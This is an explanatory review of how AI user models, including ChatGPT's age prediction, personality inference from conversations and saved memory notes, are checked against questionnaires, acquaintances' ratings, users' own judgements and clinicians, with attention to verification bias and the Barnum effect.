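Because the age predictor uses these account signals and not the chat model's activations, the predictor and the chat model can reach different conclusions about the same person. *ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes a test in which testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then wrote as young teenagers for seven days. In about 1,000 prompts, they mentioned puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies and stated the age correctly, but none of the accounts moved into the teen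 version.

A parent who saw those replies might assume that the protections for teenagers were active. But the test doesn't show how often the system misses real minors. The testers were pretending to be teenagers, so if they were adults, the age predictor was right about them and the chat model was wrong. Seven days may also be too short for a system that predicts age from habits over time.

In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the institute's testing did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice. According to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the company's main objection was that the testers hadn't waited long enough after linking teenagers' accounts to their parents'. That could explain missing alerts to parents, which the institute also tested, but not why the accounts with a stated age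 of 19 stayed in the adult version.

### Why missed minors are hard to count

An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor has a good reason to correct the error. OpenAI notifies users when a new prediction moves their account into the teen version, and they can then prove their age through a company called Persona. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult has no such reason, and the option to verify one's age doesn't appear in the settings of accounts that ChatGPT already treats as adult.

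Age checks therefore reveal many of the adults the system wrongly flags, but few of the minors it misses. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result determines who gets the more accurate examination.

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts and flags 1,000 of them as belonging to minors. The owners of 400 flagged accounts prove that they are adults, and the other 600 owners are minors. These age checks cover only flagged accounts, so they can't be used to count the minors the system missed. If it missed 50, its recall is 600 / 650, or 92%. If it missed 5,000, its recall is 600 / 5,600, or 11%.

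The service could estimate recall by checking a random sample of the 99,000 accounts that it didn't flag. If 10 of 2,000 belonged to minors, we would expect about 495 minors among all 99,000. Recall would be about 600 / 1,095, or 55%. The check would have to include people who don't want to prove their age, and would impose on the many adults among them.

Even the flagged accounts are less certain than in this example, because an account whose owner hasn't verified their age may belong to an adult. Some adults may stay in the teen version to avoid handing over a selfie or an identity document, and TechRadar reported that users saw the checks as an invasion of privacy.

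The checks also differ in quality. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a government document, a live selfie or both, and it passes either a date of birth or an age prediction to OpenAI. An age predicted from a face is itself an estimate, so the reference can be wrong. OpenAI also makes no new age predictions for users who have verified their age, who are the users whose ages it knows best.

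Keegan and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relayed the best-known figure for missed minors, 12%, from the Wall Street Journal. The reference for this figure is not public, and OpenAI's pages about the system give no error rate. The company might, for example, have tested the system on teenagers who gave their true age when they signed up. Teenagers who lied about their age may behave differently, and they are the most important ones to detect.

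The 12% figure is also of little use without the share of adults whom the system wrongly classed as minors, because OpenAI's policy of restricting accounts when in doubt catches more minors but also flags more adults.

The Decoder reports the figure alongside an estimate of 100 million underage users per week, which would mean about 12 million misclassified minors. The true number would be lower if many of them had given their real age, because OpenAI places those users in the teen version without needing to predict their age. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* said that outsiders still didn't know how well OpenAI detected teenagers who had given a false age.

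### Tests against documented ages

Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* helps to distinguish the methods companies use to check ages. *Age estimation* can use physical features such as a face. *Age inference*, which ChatGPT and YouTube use, relies on a person's behaviour. Both produce a guess, unlike a check of someone's identity document.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces, using photographs from government records that include dates of birth. Each person's age is known before the software makes its guess, and the guess doesn't affect whose age is checked, so the test can count both minors mistaken for adults and adults mistaken for minors. The results don't carry over to ChatGPT, because a face and a history of conversations contain different clues.

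A similar test of age inference would need both minors and adults to prove their age and share their chatbot histories. Zaman and Garimella's donors come closest, but their ages came from a survey and the youngest were 18, so the data can't show how often a model mistakes a minor for an adult. Including minors would usually require permission from both them and their parents, and teenagers who have lied to ChatGPT about their age may be especially unwilling to take part.

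## Personality compared with questionnaires and acquaintances' ratings

No official document records how outgoing or anxious someone is, so researchers usually check a model's personality ratings against a questionnaire. Most use the *Big Five*, a set of five broad traits. The table shows the statements in the BFI-10 questionnaire, which has two per trait.

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Statement that raises the score | Statement that lowers it |
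|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive | Is outgoing, sociable | Is reserved |
| Agreeableness | Trusting, cooperative | Is generally trusting | Tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, reliable | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | Gets nervous easily | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | Imaginative, curious | Has an active imagination | Has few artistic interests |

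People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The researcher subtracts the rating of the statement in the last column from 6, so that a higher number always means more of the trait, and then averages the two numbers. Someone who gives "does a thorough job" a 4 and "tends to be lazy" a 1 scores (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 for conscientiousness. Some psychologists measure emotional stability, which is neuroticism with the scale reversed.

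When a questionnaire has only two statements per trait, one careless answer can change a score a lot. The IPIP-50, a free questionnaire with ten statements per trait, is less sensitive to any single answer.

### Interviews about recent experiences

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 US adults from research on how people adjust to events such as illness or stress at work. The scripted interviews covered the person's day, a difficult experience, how they coped, and recent good and bad events. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 words. Participants filled in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire, in the same session, and 518 of them gave complete answers.

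GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to the ten statements and, in a separate test, their scores on the five traits.

GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings of a single statement, "tends to be lazy", had the highest correlation with people's own answers, at 0.27. For whole traits, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. On "is outgoing, sociable", the correlations for all three models were slightly below zero.

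The researchers also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, and calculated *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement values in this study were below 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In most conditions, the models were within one category of the person's own score more than 70% of the time. This is a very easy test, because with three categories, a program that always answered "moderate" would pass every time.

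When the models rated whole traits, they placed too many people in the moderate and high categories. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, they rated up to about 400 people as high, compared with about 100 on the questionnaire. On some individual statements, they instead underestimated how many people agreed. About 400 people agreed that they had an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama each predicted this for fewer than 100. The instructions for this task told the models to score only what a person had expressed, and a scripted interview about stressful events gives people few chances to show imagination.

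The ratings were much more consistent than accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested consistency by running a fourth model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on 50 of the transcripts. The reliability of its trait ratings, averaged over the three runs, was between 0.81 and 1.00. A single run would be less reliable, with the lowest figure falling to 0.81 / (3 − 2 × 0.81) = 0.59. But even for conscientiousness, where the three runs agreed almost perfectly, no model's ratings correlated more than 0.25 with the questionnaire. Correcting for random error in the questionnaire would raise this correlation only slightly.

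When the models received only the first 100 words of the interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they reached 0.22, and the full transcript did no better. The researchers also found little benefit from asking the models to reason step by step. However, both of the prompts they published for this comparison list the same three reasoning steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. The paper also words one BFI-10 statement as "has few artistic interests" in the prompt and "is full of energy" in a results table. If the researchers mixed up statements in their analysis too, some of the correlations could be too low.

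### Conversations designed to reveal personality

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, obtained higher correlations by having a model ask the questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people each held 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four about each trait. For example, to assess neuroticism, the model asked about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. It could ask a follow-up question if an answer was vague. A separate model then read all 20 of a person's conversations and scored the five traits, with instructions to give more weight to what people did than to how they described themselves. Finally, the participants filled in the IPIP-50.

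The model's scores correlated 0.58 with the questionnaire for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. These figures are very uncertain because the study had only 33 participants, not the 100 the researchers had hoped for. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness. The interview study's correlation of 0.25 has a narrower interval, from 0.17 to 0.33. Chance in who took part could explain the difference between the two studies on every trait except extraversion, where the difference is clearly too large.

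The choice of questions most likely explains that difference. The Tartu model asked people how they approach strangers at social events and whether they would rather spend a tiring evening alone or call a friend. It also asked, "How do you feel about being the center of attention?" The researchers had tried to avoid overlap with the questionnaire, the IPIP-50, but it contains the statement "Don't mind being the center of attention". For that item, the model only had to turn a spoken answer into a number. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can conduct a personality assessment, which is easier than inferring someone's personality while helping them with a spreadsheet.

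The length of the questionnaire probably explains less. If the two statements per trait in the BFI-10 have a reliability of only 0.60, ten statements of the same quality would have a reliability of 0.88, which would raise a correlation of 0.25 only to about 0.30. The studies also used different models and different kinds of people. The Tartu participants were mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology. They all talked to the model before answering the questionnaire, so describing their behaviour may have influenced their answers.

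Results from other studies fall between these two. Matšenas and colleagues cite correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading Facebook posts, and an average of 0.37 for a model trained on job interviews.

The Tartu paper describes the two methods as statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because their average scores did not differ significantly. But the averages could match even if the methods disagreed about individuals, for example if a model rated half the participants far too high and the other half far too low. With so few people, the test could also have missed real differences, as the researchers acknowledge for conscientiousness.

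Participants rated the accuracy of both the conversation scores and the questionnaire scores at about 4 out of 5, with no significant difference on any trait. Yet the two sets of scores often disagreed. For agreeableness, their correlation was 0.38, so the conversation scores accounted for only 14% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Participants who considered one set accurate tended to consider the other accurate too, so the ratings may partly reflect how easily a person is satisfied. People also readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, so their approval is weak evidence that a profile is true.

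### What people know about themselves and what their friends know

A model can disagree with a questionnaire and still be right, because people can misjudge their own personalities. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people are the best judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as neuroticism. Others should be better at judging highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intellect, because how people want to see themselves can distort their self-ratings.

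Vazire collected self-ratings from 165 people, along with ratings by four friends and up to four strangers each, and used the participants' behaviour in the laboratory as the reference. To measure anxiety, for example, a stern experimenter asked them to give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and observers later looked for nervous movements in the videos. Vazire's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and self-ratings and friends' ratings were equally accurate for assertiveness and talkativeness.

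The friends also rated the participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. Their ratings still distinguished more intelligent participants from less intelligent ones better than the self-ratings did, which is another example of how a judge can rank people correctly even when the average rating is wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether acquaintances judge visible traits more accurately than people judge themselves. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, from David Funder's textbook, describes a study in which acquaintances' ratings of assertiveness and talkativeness predicted laboratory behaviour better than self-ratings did. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl studied behaviour outside the laboratory, using a recorder that participants carried for four days and that recorded intermittently. Self-ratings and ratings by people close to the participants were about equally accurate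 overall, but self-ratings were more accurate for how much participants argued, while the other ratings were more accurate for how often they went to class.

A user model could differ from a self-report and still be right, particularly about a trait like creativity. If they differ on how anxious someone feels, the self-report deserves more trust.

### Comparing models with acquaintances

Acquaintances' ratings also show how high a correlation with self-reports we can reasonably expect. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies of 44,178 people whom others had rated. The table compares its averages for a single rater with the results for language models. All figures are correlations with people's self-reports.

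| Trait | Stranger | Work colleague | Friend | Family member | Best model, interviews | Model, Tartu conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.15 or less | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Openness | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.15 or less | 0.46 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 or less | 0.44 |
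| Agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.15 or less | 0.38 |

Ratings from the models given interviews matched people's self-reports roughly as well as strangers' or colleagues' ratings do. The Tartu model did as well as family members, but people had just answered its questions about the traits being rated, and its figures are imprecise. Even family members' ratings correlate less than 0.5 with self-reports, so a user model with a correlation of 0.4 would be about as close to self-reports as friends' ratings are.

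Colleagues rated most traits little more accurately than strangers did, although they may see a person every day. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than frequent contact. If the same is true of chatbots, years of coding questions may reveal less about a user's personality than one conversation about a divorce.

Strangers agree with each other more than they agree with the person they are rating. Connelly and Ones found correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 between two strangers' ratings, depending on the trait, compared with 0.08 to 0.22 between a stranger's rating and a self-report. Shared stereotypes could produce this pattern. In an experiment by Blackman and Funder, judges watched people talk on video for 5 to 30 minutes. Those who watched longer agreed better with the people's own descriptions (0.27 compared with 0.21), but hardly better with each other (0.26 compared with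 0.24). Funder proposes that the judges began with the same stereotypes and gradually replaced them with what they saw. Two language models that give a user the same personality scores may likewise be relying on the same stereotype.

Acquaintances' ratings can predict academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings can. Another person's rating of a student's conscientiousness correlated 0.41 with academic achievement, after correction for errors in the grades. Two earlier reviews found correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 for self-ratings. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* found that even acquaintances who knew a person only outside work predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, so the advantage does not depend on seeing how someone behaves at work.

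But one acquaintance is not enough for a good reference. Two friends' ratings of the same person correlate only 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the trait. Connelly and Ones calculate that a combined rating needs five raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 when single ratings correlate 0.45, and ten when they correlate 0.30.

### How an accurate judgement comes about

Funder's *Realistic Accuracy Model* helps to explain where a judgement of personality goes wrong. In W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, another part of the textbook, Funder describes four steps, using courage as the example:

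1. **Relevance:** the person does something that reveals the trait, such as running into a burning building to save a family.
2. **Availability:** the judge is in a position to see it.
3. **Detection:** the judge notices it.
4. **Utilisation:** the judge interprets it correctly, as a sign of courage.

The judgement fails if any step fails. A chatbot can fail at the first step because most requests for help reveal little about personality, and at the second because it sees only what the user types. Better questions help with these two steps, while a better language model would help only with the last two. Funder similarly notes that people's behaviour at a party reveals more about their extraversion than their behaviour on a bus does.

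The interview study does not show whether the transcripts contained too little information or the models misread it. The researchers had removed punctuation and shortened filler phrases and repeated words, which could have been signs of nervousness. Asking psychologists to rate the same transcripts would help to separate the two explanations. The information was probably missing if the psychologists did no better than the models, whereas a much better result would mean that the models had failed to use it.

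There is some reason to expect that people would do better than the models. Funder describes an experiment in which participants listened to recorded interviews and then rated the speakers' personalities. Interviews about thoughts and feelings led to more accurate ratings than interviews about daily activities, judged against ratings by the speakers themselves and their close friends. Zhu and colleagues' interviews included both kinds of question. But the listeners in that experiment could hear the speakers' voices, while the models had only text.

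### Facebook likes checked against several references

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared a computer's judgements with self-reports, friends' ratings and facts about people's lives. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook likes, the pages and products they had publicly marked as liked. The computer's predictions correlated 0.56 with the self-reports, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends.

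This comparison gave the computer an advantage. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused the predictions, Youyou and colleagues trained a regression to predict questionnaire scores from likes and tested it on people left out of the training. The computer had therefore learned from thousands of examples how people with particular likes answer this questionnaire, while friends had to rely on their own understanding of the questions.

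The other references do not depend on how people answer the personality questionnaire. Computer models agreed with each other more than human judges agreed with one another, but the models' agreement could come from shared errors. The computer's judgements also predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did, which is stronger evidence of accuracy. For some outcomes, they also predicted better than people's own personality scores.

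A possible explanation is that the computer avoided some of the random error in a single questionnaire by combining many likes. But likes can predict an outcome without revealing personality. Someone who likes several brands of beer probably drinks more than average, however conscientious they are. If the computer's conscientiousness score partly reflects those likes, it could predict drinking better than the questionnaire while being a worse measure of conscientiousness. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons between traits and methods would help detect this.

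The study also predates chatbots based on large language models. The researchers trained their model only to judge personality from Likes, so its correlation of 0.56 isn't evidence of how well a language model can judge personality from a conversation.

### Predicting moods and traits from activations

A study that measures people's moods repeatedly can test how well a model represents both their usual mood and their variation around it. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*. They used activations, which they call hidden states, from four small language models, including GPT-2 and HaRT, which keeps a running summary of an author's earlier writing.

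In the first dataset, 120 US service workers wrote about how they were feeling up to three times a day, over at least two 14-day periods. Each time, they rated their mood from negative to positive (*valence*) and their energy from low to high (*arousal*). In the second, 180 people wrote responses to news articles and reported how much empathy and distress they felt. The researchers trained regressions to predict these ratings from the activations, and tested them on people left out of the training. The trait-like measures are each person's ratings averaged over time, not Big Five scores.

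The table gives the correlations for a version of HaRT with further training on the workers' essays.

| Measure | Single essay | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Arousal | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Empathy | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Distress | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Averaging made valence easier to predict, probably because it removes some of the random variation in single ratings, but it made empathy harder to predict. A sad article may make most readers feel empathy, so a regression can predict a person's response to it without knowing much about them. Averaging over many articles reduces that advantage, and the regression then has to predict how the person differs from others.

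Most of these correlations are much higher than those for personality in the interview study, but the task was easier. The workers wrote about their feelings at about the time they rated them, so they could state the answer outright in their essays. A comparison with simple word counts would show how much the activations add beyond them. Like results from other probes trained on self-reports, these results don't show that the language models use this information when they write.

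In the version of HaRT shown in the table, the average of the activations for all the words gave a correlation of 0.77 for a person's average valence, compared with 0.65 for the component designed to represent the author. Researchers therefore can't assume that a user model lies in the part of the network meant to hold it.

### Missing comparisons with acquaintances and behaviour

A limited search found no study from 2026 that checks a language model's inferences about personality against acquaintances' ratings or recorded behaviour, though some may exist. The Tartu study and the interview study both rely on self-reports alone, so when a model's inference about a user's creativity contradicts the user's own report, neither study can show whether the inference is wrong or whether the user's friends would confirm it.

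A study testing a model's judgments of its users' personalities would need users to share ordinary conversations, fill in a long questionnaire and nominate at least five people who know them to rate them. These raters should not see the conversations or the model's ratings. Spouses and close friends would be more useful than colleagues. For traits that show in behaviour, like conscientiousness, the researchers could add records such as attendance or missed deadlines, as long as the users had not mentioned them to the model.

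## Users, annotators and clinicians as judges of a profile

Some user models consist of sentences instead of scores or categories. For example, ChatGPT has saved notes that a user is preparing for a job interview or wants concise replies. No standard questionnaire covers such statements, so researchers usually show them to someone and ask whether they are accurate.

Judges asked to rate a statement in a profile can take the question to be whether the conversation supports the statement, whether it is true of the person, or whether the person likes it. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for beginner guitar lessons, and the assistant notes that she is learning the guitar. A stranger who reads the conversation may find the note reasonable. The woman knows it is false, because the lessons are for her son, but she may not mind. If the assistant also notes that she is short of money, she may confirm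 that this is true and still want it deleted.

### Annotators who have only the conversation

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Llama 3.3 extracted lasting user attributes, such as being a Java developer, from conversations. Three annotators who had never met the users then judged whether the conversations supported each of 1,983 attributes, marking it "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense". The attributes described 77 users: 47 real ones from the WildChat collection and 30 from synthetic datasets.

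WildChat doesn't identify its users, so the researchers grouped conversations by IP address. A family or an office can share an address, so an attribute could fit the conversations even if the profile as a whole doesn't describe any one person.

The annotators often disagreed. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.314. If two annotators each accepted 60% of the attributes and had only two labels, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.314 would mean they agreed on 67%. The annotators doubted or rejected an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real instead of synthetic.

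GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 doubtful or rejected attributes by the most likely problem.

| Problem | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The passage shown does not support the attribute |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
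| Not meaningful on its own | 6.0% | The attribute describes only the current task or document |
| Other | 3.7% | – |

These shares are based on GPT-5.4's explanations of other people's doubts. Its instructions named overgeneralisation as an especially important category, which may have raised that category's share.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to identify weak attributes, and sent the ones it flagged back to the extraction model for revision. In a test with 250 attributes, the average acceptance rate rose from 58% to above 90%.

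That is a large improvement in how well the conversations support the attributes, but it doesn't show that the profiles became more informative, because making a statement vaguer can also make it acceptable. For example, "is learning French" could become "has asked about a French text", which nobody would dispute but hardly helps an assistant.

Language models were less reliable at finding the weak attributes. GPT-5.4 caught only 48% of them when given the same instructions as the annotators. After the researchers added a description of the typical errors, it caught 97%, but the annotators had accepted more than half of the attributes it flagged. The trained classifier caught 93%, and 59% of its flags were correct.

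Language models also agreed with each other more than with people. In a second task, annotators and five models judged whether an attribute should influence the answer to a given request. The average kappa was 0.597 between models, 0.426 between annotators and 0.300 between a model and an annotator. Each annotator considered about 20% of the attributes relevant, while the models chose 40% to 60%. A panel of models would therefore have agreed with each other more than the annotators did, but misjudged what people consider relevant.

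### Grounded notes can be false

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved in memory, taken from the donated histories of 80 users. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", and found a request to save something for only 4% of the notes. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 users and found signs of a request for only 0.6%. Since ChatGPT saves most of these notes without being asked, we can't assume that users have checked them.

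Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. This figure measures how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history. The overlap was 47% with just the message that triggered the note, and 63% with the whole conversation up to that point. The 84% comparison also included notes that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so a new note could count as grounded because it repeated an old mistake.

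A profile entry can also share most of its words with a user's statement and contradict it, as "User is allergic to nuts" does with "My son is allergic to nuts, but I'm not."

To take meaning into account, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how well the user's history supported each note. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94%. Some notes may have been rated too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

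Even a well-supported note can be false, because users don't write only about themselves or only to state facts. They ask questions for friends, paste in other people's texts, make jokes and invent characters. A user who asked for bands like Nirvana received the note "User likes Nirvana". The user may well like Nirvana, but could also have been choosing music for someone else's party. Garimella describes a note recording a user's belief that they may have antisocial personality disorder. The note can accurately record what the user wrote even if the user does not have the disorder.

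Notes can also become false after ChatGPT saves them. A note such as "Is preparing for a job interview" may be true for only a week, but the conversation it came from will still support it after that.

### Asking the users themselves

Users can usually say whether such statements are true. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated inferences about themselves. OpenAI models generated 7,395 inferences in total from a selection of each person's recent conversations, and each participant rated about 12. Participants chose half of these as ones that stood out, and the software chose the other half for their sensitivity.

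Participants gave separate ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much they agreed that the inference was accurate, that it would be valuable for the system to know, and that they were comfortable with the system having made it. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences (77%) accurate.

Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They saw little value in the system knowing 23 of the 166, and they were uncomfortable with 15. One participant felt that an inference touching on gender identity was "a little bit of a violation", and another didn't want the system to reveal unpublished research ideas. Participants were also uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate.

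A single question about whether a profile is good would mix these reactions. Separate questions may not fully separate them either, since someone who dislikes a true statement may deny it. Ratings of accuracy and usefulness correlated at 0.65. This may be because accurate inferences are more useful, or because people rate an inference they like highly on both questions.

Users reported mistakes similar to those in the annotation study. The software treated a detail in a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant. It inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course, and a lasting habit from a single request. In another case, the text came from someone else using the same account. Users could explain why a text was in the chat, which an annotator often can't tell from the conversation.

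The 77% cannot be taken as the share of all 7,395 inferences that were accurate, because neither the participants nor the software picked the rated inferences at random. Participants also saw the messages behind each inference, so some may have rated how well the inference followed from the messages rather than whether it was accurate. No participant rated inferences about other people, so some of the inferences rated accurate might have fitted almost any regular ChatGPT user.

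### Why people accept descriptions that fit everyone

People can find a description of themselves accurate even if it contains nothing specific to them. Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) with 39 psychology students. They filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received the same typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Most of its 13 statements came from an astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

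The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4.

The students may have been right about themselves. All but one said they tended to be self-critical, and many people are. The sketch therefore had normative accuracy but no distinctive accuracy, since it did not distinguish one student from another.

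The students were more discriminating when they marked each statement as true, false or uncertain than when they rated the whole sketch. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average, and only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Some gave the whole sketch a perfect score after accepting only eight statements. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of individual statements.

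The students also approved of the questionnaire. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but rated the questionnaire 4 out of 5 as a way of revealing personality. Users who like a profile may likewise overestimate how well the assistant understands them. The Tartu participants also gave about 4 out of 5 to two sets of personality scores that often disagreed.

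Psychologists now call this the *Barnum effect*. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed later experiments and found that people generally accepted a sketch more readily if they believed it was written specifically for them, and if it was favourable. An assistant's profile meets the first condition because it comes from the user's own conversations, and it also meets the second if it is flattering.

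The review also warns that clients' praise may encourage psychologists to write vague descriptions. Training a model on users' approval of its profiles could cause the same problem.

The Barnum effect already appears with chatbots. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes people on Chinese social media who had DeepSeek tell their fortunes. Many called the results highly or even "scarily" accurate. The study attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations. People with no interest in fortune-telling were also unlikely to join these discussions.

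Asking users whether a profile describes them as unique people might help identify vague profiles. In one experiment that Dickson and Kelly discuss, people rated vague feedback as more accurate than feedback from a real personality test, but also as less individual. But in other experiments, people considered a vague sketch truer of themselves than of people in general, so they don't always notice how widely it applies.

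### Mixing in other people's profiles

A better safeguard is to show users several profiles without telling them which is theirs. *Science versus the stars* (2008) gave 52 students one real and one false summary of their personality and asked them to identify the real one. The students did better than chance when the summaries came from a personality questionnaire, but not when they came from astrological charts. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of summary, so the ratings alone would have made astrology look better than it was.

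Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, used other people's profiles to test descriptions written by language models. They recruited 64 employees of the music service Deezer. Each employee rated 12 profiles based on their own listening and 5 based on other people's, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers scored each real profile by subtracting the employee's median rating of the other people's profiles:

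score = rating of own profile − median rating of other people's profiles

Comparing people's ratings of their own profiles with their ratings of other people's corrects for those who rate everything highly. Employees generally rated their own profiles higher, so the profiles contained information about individual taste.

But the scores also depended on which model had written the profile. Llama's profiles scored highest, although all three models had received the same listening data. They were also the longest, averaging 638 characters compared with 396 for Gemini's. Employees may have responded partly to the style. To rule this out, each profile should be compared with profiles of similar length from the same model. Musical taste is also easier to recognise than personality, because a profile can name a genre the person knows they play every day.

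Carlson (1983), in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, used a control group to account for some profiles being more appealing than others. Each of 83 volunteers tried to pick out their own astrological profile from a set of three. Volunteers in the control group saw the same sets, in which none of the profiles was about them. If one profile is more flattering than the others, both groups should choose it more often.

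Suppose a researcher shows each of 100 users their own profile and three invented ones, and 45% choose correctly, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The invented profiles are rather bland, however, and 35% of the control group choose the profile written for the user they were matched with. Self-recognition therefore accounts for only 10 of the 20 percentage points above chance.

The choice of comparison profiles also determines what the test can show. A nurse could recognise her profile from the word "nurse" even if its description of her personality was entirely wrong. To prevent this, researchers can remove facts that users have stated and choose comparison profiles from people of similar age, occupation and country. To test a single attribute, they can show two versions of the same profile that differ only in that attribute, such as whether the user likes detailed explanations.

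Users can choose the right profile even if some of its statements are false, so researchers can also mix individual statements from several profiles and ask users which are true of them. If users accept 80% of the statements from their own profiles and 65% of those from other people's, only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence of knowledge about individuals. The difference would be zero for the sketch that all 39 students received, because every student's statements were the same.

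A user's failure to recognise a profile is hard to interpret. Carlson's volunteers couldn't pick out their own astrological profiles, but they also couldn't pick out their own results from an established 480-question personality test. Carlson therefore drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of the experiment.

In a second part of the study, astrologers received a volunteer's birth chart and three sets of results from the personality test, and tried to pick the volunteer's set. They did no better than chance. This test did not depend on the volunteers recognising themselves. Researchers could test a user model the same way, by asking judges to match its profiles to questionnaire results. Users' friends could also try to identify the right profile.

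### Clinicians' judgements of distress

Users may not be the best judges of some of their own mental states. For example, someone in a manic episode may feel perfectly well. A researcher might ask a clinician instead, though clinicians disagree with one another.

Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to conversations about serious mental health situations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two clinicians can agree that someone is in crisis but disagree about the best reply, so these figures don't show how reliably clinicians recognise distress in a chat.

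OpenAI calls this agreement fair, but the percentages include agreement by chance. If clinicians considered half of the responses desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the reported range would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28.

The company also estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. It cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably because these conversations are rare. The estimates describe signs in the text, not how many users have a diagnosable condition.

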